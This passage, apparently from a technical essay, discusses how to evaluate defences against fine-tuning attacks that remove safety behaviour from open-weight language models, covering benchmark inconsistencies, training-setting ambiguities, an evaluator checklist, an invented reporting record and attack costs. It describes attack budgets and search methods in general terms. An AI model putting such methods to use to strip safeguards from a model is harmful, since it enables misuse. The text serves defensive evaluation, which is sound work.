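This calculation assumes that the attacks left general ability roughly unchanged. It is also sensitive to how answers are scored. About 8 percentage points of TAR's MMLU-Pro loss came from answers that did not follow the requested format. Restoring those points would raise TAR's score to 0.26 and its product to 0.062, putting it ahead of the undefended model again.

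The benchmarks also test different things, since TamperTest measures hazardous biology knowledge and TamperBench measures compliance with harmful requests. Neither verdict is wrong, but a reader with only the final score can't tell whether TAR made the model safer or just less capable. Evaluators should publish separate scores for harmfulness and general ability, before and after the attack, along with any combined score.

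The verdict on a defence can also change between versions of the same benchmark. In a workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". Their conference paper, which mostly calls the same defence CRL, reports an average harmfulness of 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as for the undefended model. Anyone who cites a benchmark result should say which version it comes from.

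### A step limit with two readings

Even a detailed list of settings can leave the size of an attack unclear. For TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks, Hossain and colleagues list both one epoch (about 85 steps on one processor) and a step limit of up to 1,024. These settings conflict because a run that stops after one epoch can't last 1,024 steps.

According to the software's documentation, a positive step limit overrides the number of epochs. Until November 2023, the documentation warned that training on some kinds of data set might stop before reaching the limit if the data ran out. *Fix max_steps documentation regarding the end-of-training condition* (Gallouédec, 2023) replaced that warning with a statement that training goes through the data again until it reaches the limit.

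The design of the search also makes it almost certain that the step limit applies. Hossain and colleagues say they added longer runs for models that learn slowly, but if every run stopped after one pass through the data, the four longest limits (128, 256, 512 and 1,024) would all produce the same run. However, the example in the toolkit's README turns the limit off by setting it to −1 and specifies one epoch, so someone who copied it would train for a single pass.

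The batch size adds a second ambiguity. The published figure of 16 is per processor, and Hugging Face's *Trainer* multiplies it by the number of processors sharing the data. TamperBench supports several processors, so the same settings can describe very different attacks:

| Processors | What ends the longest run | Steps | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step limit | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 1 | One epoch | 85 | 1,350 |
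| 4 | Step limit | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| 4 | One epoch | 22 | 1,350 |

The largest of these attacks is almost 49 times as large as the smallest. Also reporting the effective batch size and the number of steps completed would remove the ambiguity.

It is also unclear whether the seed changed between trials. The published search space doesn't include a seed, and the README example fixes it at 42. If the searches did the same, all 40 trials would have started from the same random choices and covered many settings but little of the variation between seeds. Publishing the seed of every trial would save readers from having to check the search code.

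### The five-point checklist

Qi and colleagues end their re-tests with a checklist for people who evaluate defences. They first recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst result. They then recommend widely used and thoroughly tested attack code, because a badly written attack makes a defence look strong. The trainer comparison supports this advice, but standard software has its own defaults, which the evaluator still needs to record.

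Third, evaluators should test every relevant kind of fine-tuning or narrow their claims. Few teams can cover all the combinations of settings, so most should narrow their claims.

The fourth recommendation is to run a broad set of safety and utility tests, because safeguards such as TAR can have side effects. Qi and colleagues asked the second TAR checkpoint 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with nonsense. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity was 16.4 for this checkpoint, compared with 3.8 for the undefended model. The checkpoint also complied with 32% of the unsafe requests in a general test, up from 22%, so a safeguard for biology had apparently weakened refusal elsewhere.

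Finally, according to the checklist, evaluators should try other question formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data before claiming that a model has "unlearned" something.

These recommendations would prevent most of the errors in the original tests of RepNoise and TAR, but they mainly cover how to run a test. To reproduce an attack budget, another evaluator also needs to know how many trials the original evaluator ran, what happened in the failed ones, and whether they fixed the flip threshold beforehand.

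### A reporting record

The record below has a field for each factor that can change the result. It is an invented example that describes tests of an 8-billion-parameter chat model.

| Field | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Access, permitted methods and limits | Holds the weights; LoRA only; at most 200 harmful examples and 40 search trials |
| Data | Source, filtering, unique examples, length, overlap with the test | Random samples from a pool of 2,000 harmful questions and answers; average of 300 tokens, 200 of them in the response; no test prompts in the pool |
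| Training settings | Optimizer, steps completed, effective batch size, schedule, clipping, tokens in the loss | AdamW; four passes through the data; effective batch size of 16; gradients clipped; loss on responses only; full settings in an attached file |
| Ranges searched | Every setting varied, with its limits | Learning rate over a thousandfold range; four ranks; two schedules; best rate well inside the range |
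| Trials | Number, and how the evaluator chose them | 40 random trials, each on 200 examples |
| Seeds | What each seed controls, and the number of repeats | New seed and new sample for every run; best settings repeated 10 times at each of 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples |
| Outcome | Score, grader, threshold, starting score, benign control, result of each run | Threshold of 0.6 for average harmfulness on 300 new prompts, fixed in advance; 0.05 before the attack; at most 0.12 after harmless training; flips in 0, 2, 6 and 10 of the 10 repeats |
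| Utility | Test, limit and baseline | General-knowledge accuracy of at least 55.8%, which is 90% of the released model's 62% |
| Failures | Every trial that did not count as a flip, and why | In the search, 6 trials flipped, 27 stayed below the threshold, 5 crossed it but failed the utility limit, and 2 had a loss that exploded |
| Software | Exact versions of the model, trainer, test code and grader; hardware | Checkpoint identifier, library versions and code version in the attached file; one processor |

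The evaluator could then claim: "With access to the weights, an attacker fine-tuned this model on 100 harmful examples, each seen four times, using LoRA settings chosen from 40 random trials. The model flipped in 6 of 10 runs while keeping at least 90% of its general-knowledge score."

A reader can check from the record that four passes through 100 examples make 400 examples seen, or 25 steps with batches of 16. The search and the repeats together covered 47,000 examples, so the headline run used less than 1% of the training behind the result. The reader can also see how uncertain the result is, since 6 flips in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

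The same record would not support a claim that the model withstands fine-tuning on 25 examples. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and the evaluator chose the settings based on how they performed with 200 examples, so others might work better with 25. The record also does not support any claim about full fine-tuning.

Publishing everything could help attackers. A team can publish the ranges, counts and results, and share the harmful data and the most effective settings only with other evaluators. Readers could then judge the claim without receiving a ready-made attack.

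### Who might ask for the evidence

Developers may need such records for legal as well as scientific reasons. Qi and colleagues cite legal arguments that a developer could be liable for negligence if it fails to protect a model against misuse through easy fine-tuning. They also cite SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have created this kind of liability. They describe 2024 guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as an early official suggestion that durable safeguards could help manage the risks of open-weight models.

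A duty of reasonable care does not specify a number of steps, seeds or trials, so a developer would have to argue that its own tests were adequate. Writing only that a model "resists fine-tuning" would do little to support that argument. A complete record would let a court or regulator compare the attacks the developer tried with those that were cheap and well known at the time.

### Cost, and a minimum version

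Repeating a short attack costs little. The table uses the operation counts that Qi and colleagues estimated, the speed implied by O'Brien and colleagues' 34 processor-hours for one long attack, and an illustrative price of $3 per processor-hour:

| Attack | Operations per run | Time per run | Price of 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 1,000 examples | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.4 minutes | about $4 |
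| RepNoise, 10,000 examples | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 14 minutes | about $42 |
| TAR, 1,000 steps with batches of 64 | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | about 2.3 hours | about $410 |

These prices leave out testing, which can take more compute than a short attack. In the invented evaluation, training all 80 models would take under two processor-hours. Testing them would require generating and grading 24,000 answers to harmful prompts and running the utility test 80 times. An evaluator can save money by testing every model on a small set of prompts first and using the full set only for models near or above the threshold.

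Staff time is probably the larger cost for a small team. The toolkit from Hossain and colleagues can reduce it by running a 50-trial search with a single command. The team should still save the full list of settings from each run, including the defaults it didn't change.

A small team could start with one kind of attack, one number of examples and a standard trainer. It could run ten random trials, repeat the best settings with five new seeds, and add one run on harmless data. If it is testing a defence, it should also run the best attack on the undefended model to check that the attack works. With this check, the total is 17 runs, which is enough to show that a fragile model breaks but too few to show that a model resists. If no attack run produces a flip, the team should report "no flip in 15 attack runs" and give the settings it tried.

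A team that is short of money should run fewer attacks and use fewer examples before it drops any field from the record. Each field takes a line or two to fill in, and another evaluator can't repeat even a very large study if the effective batch size or the number of trials is missing.
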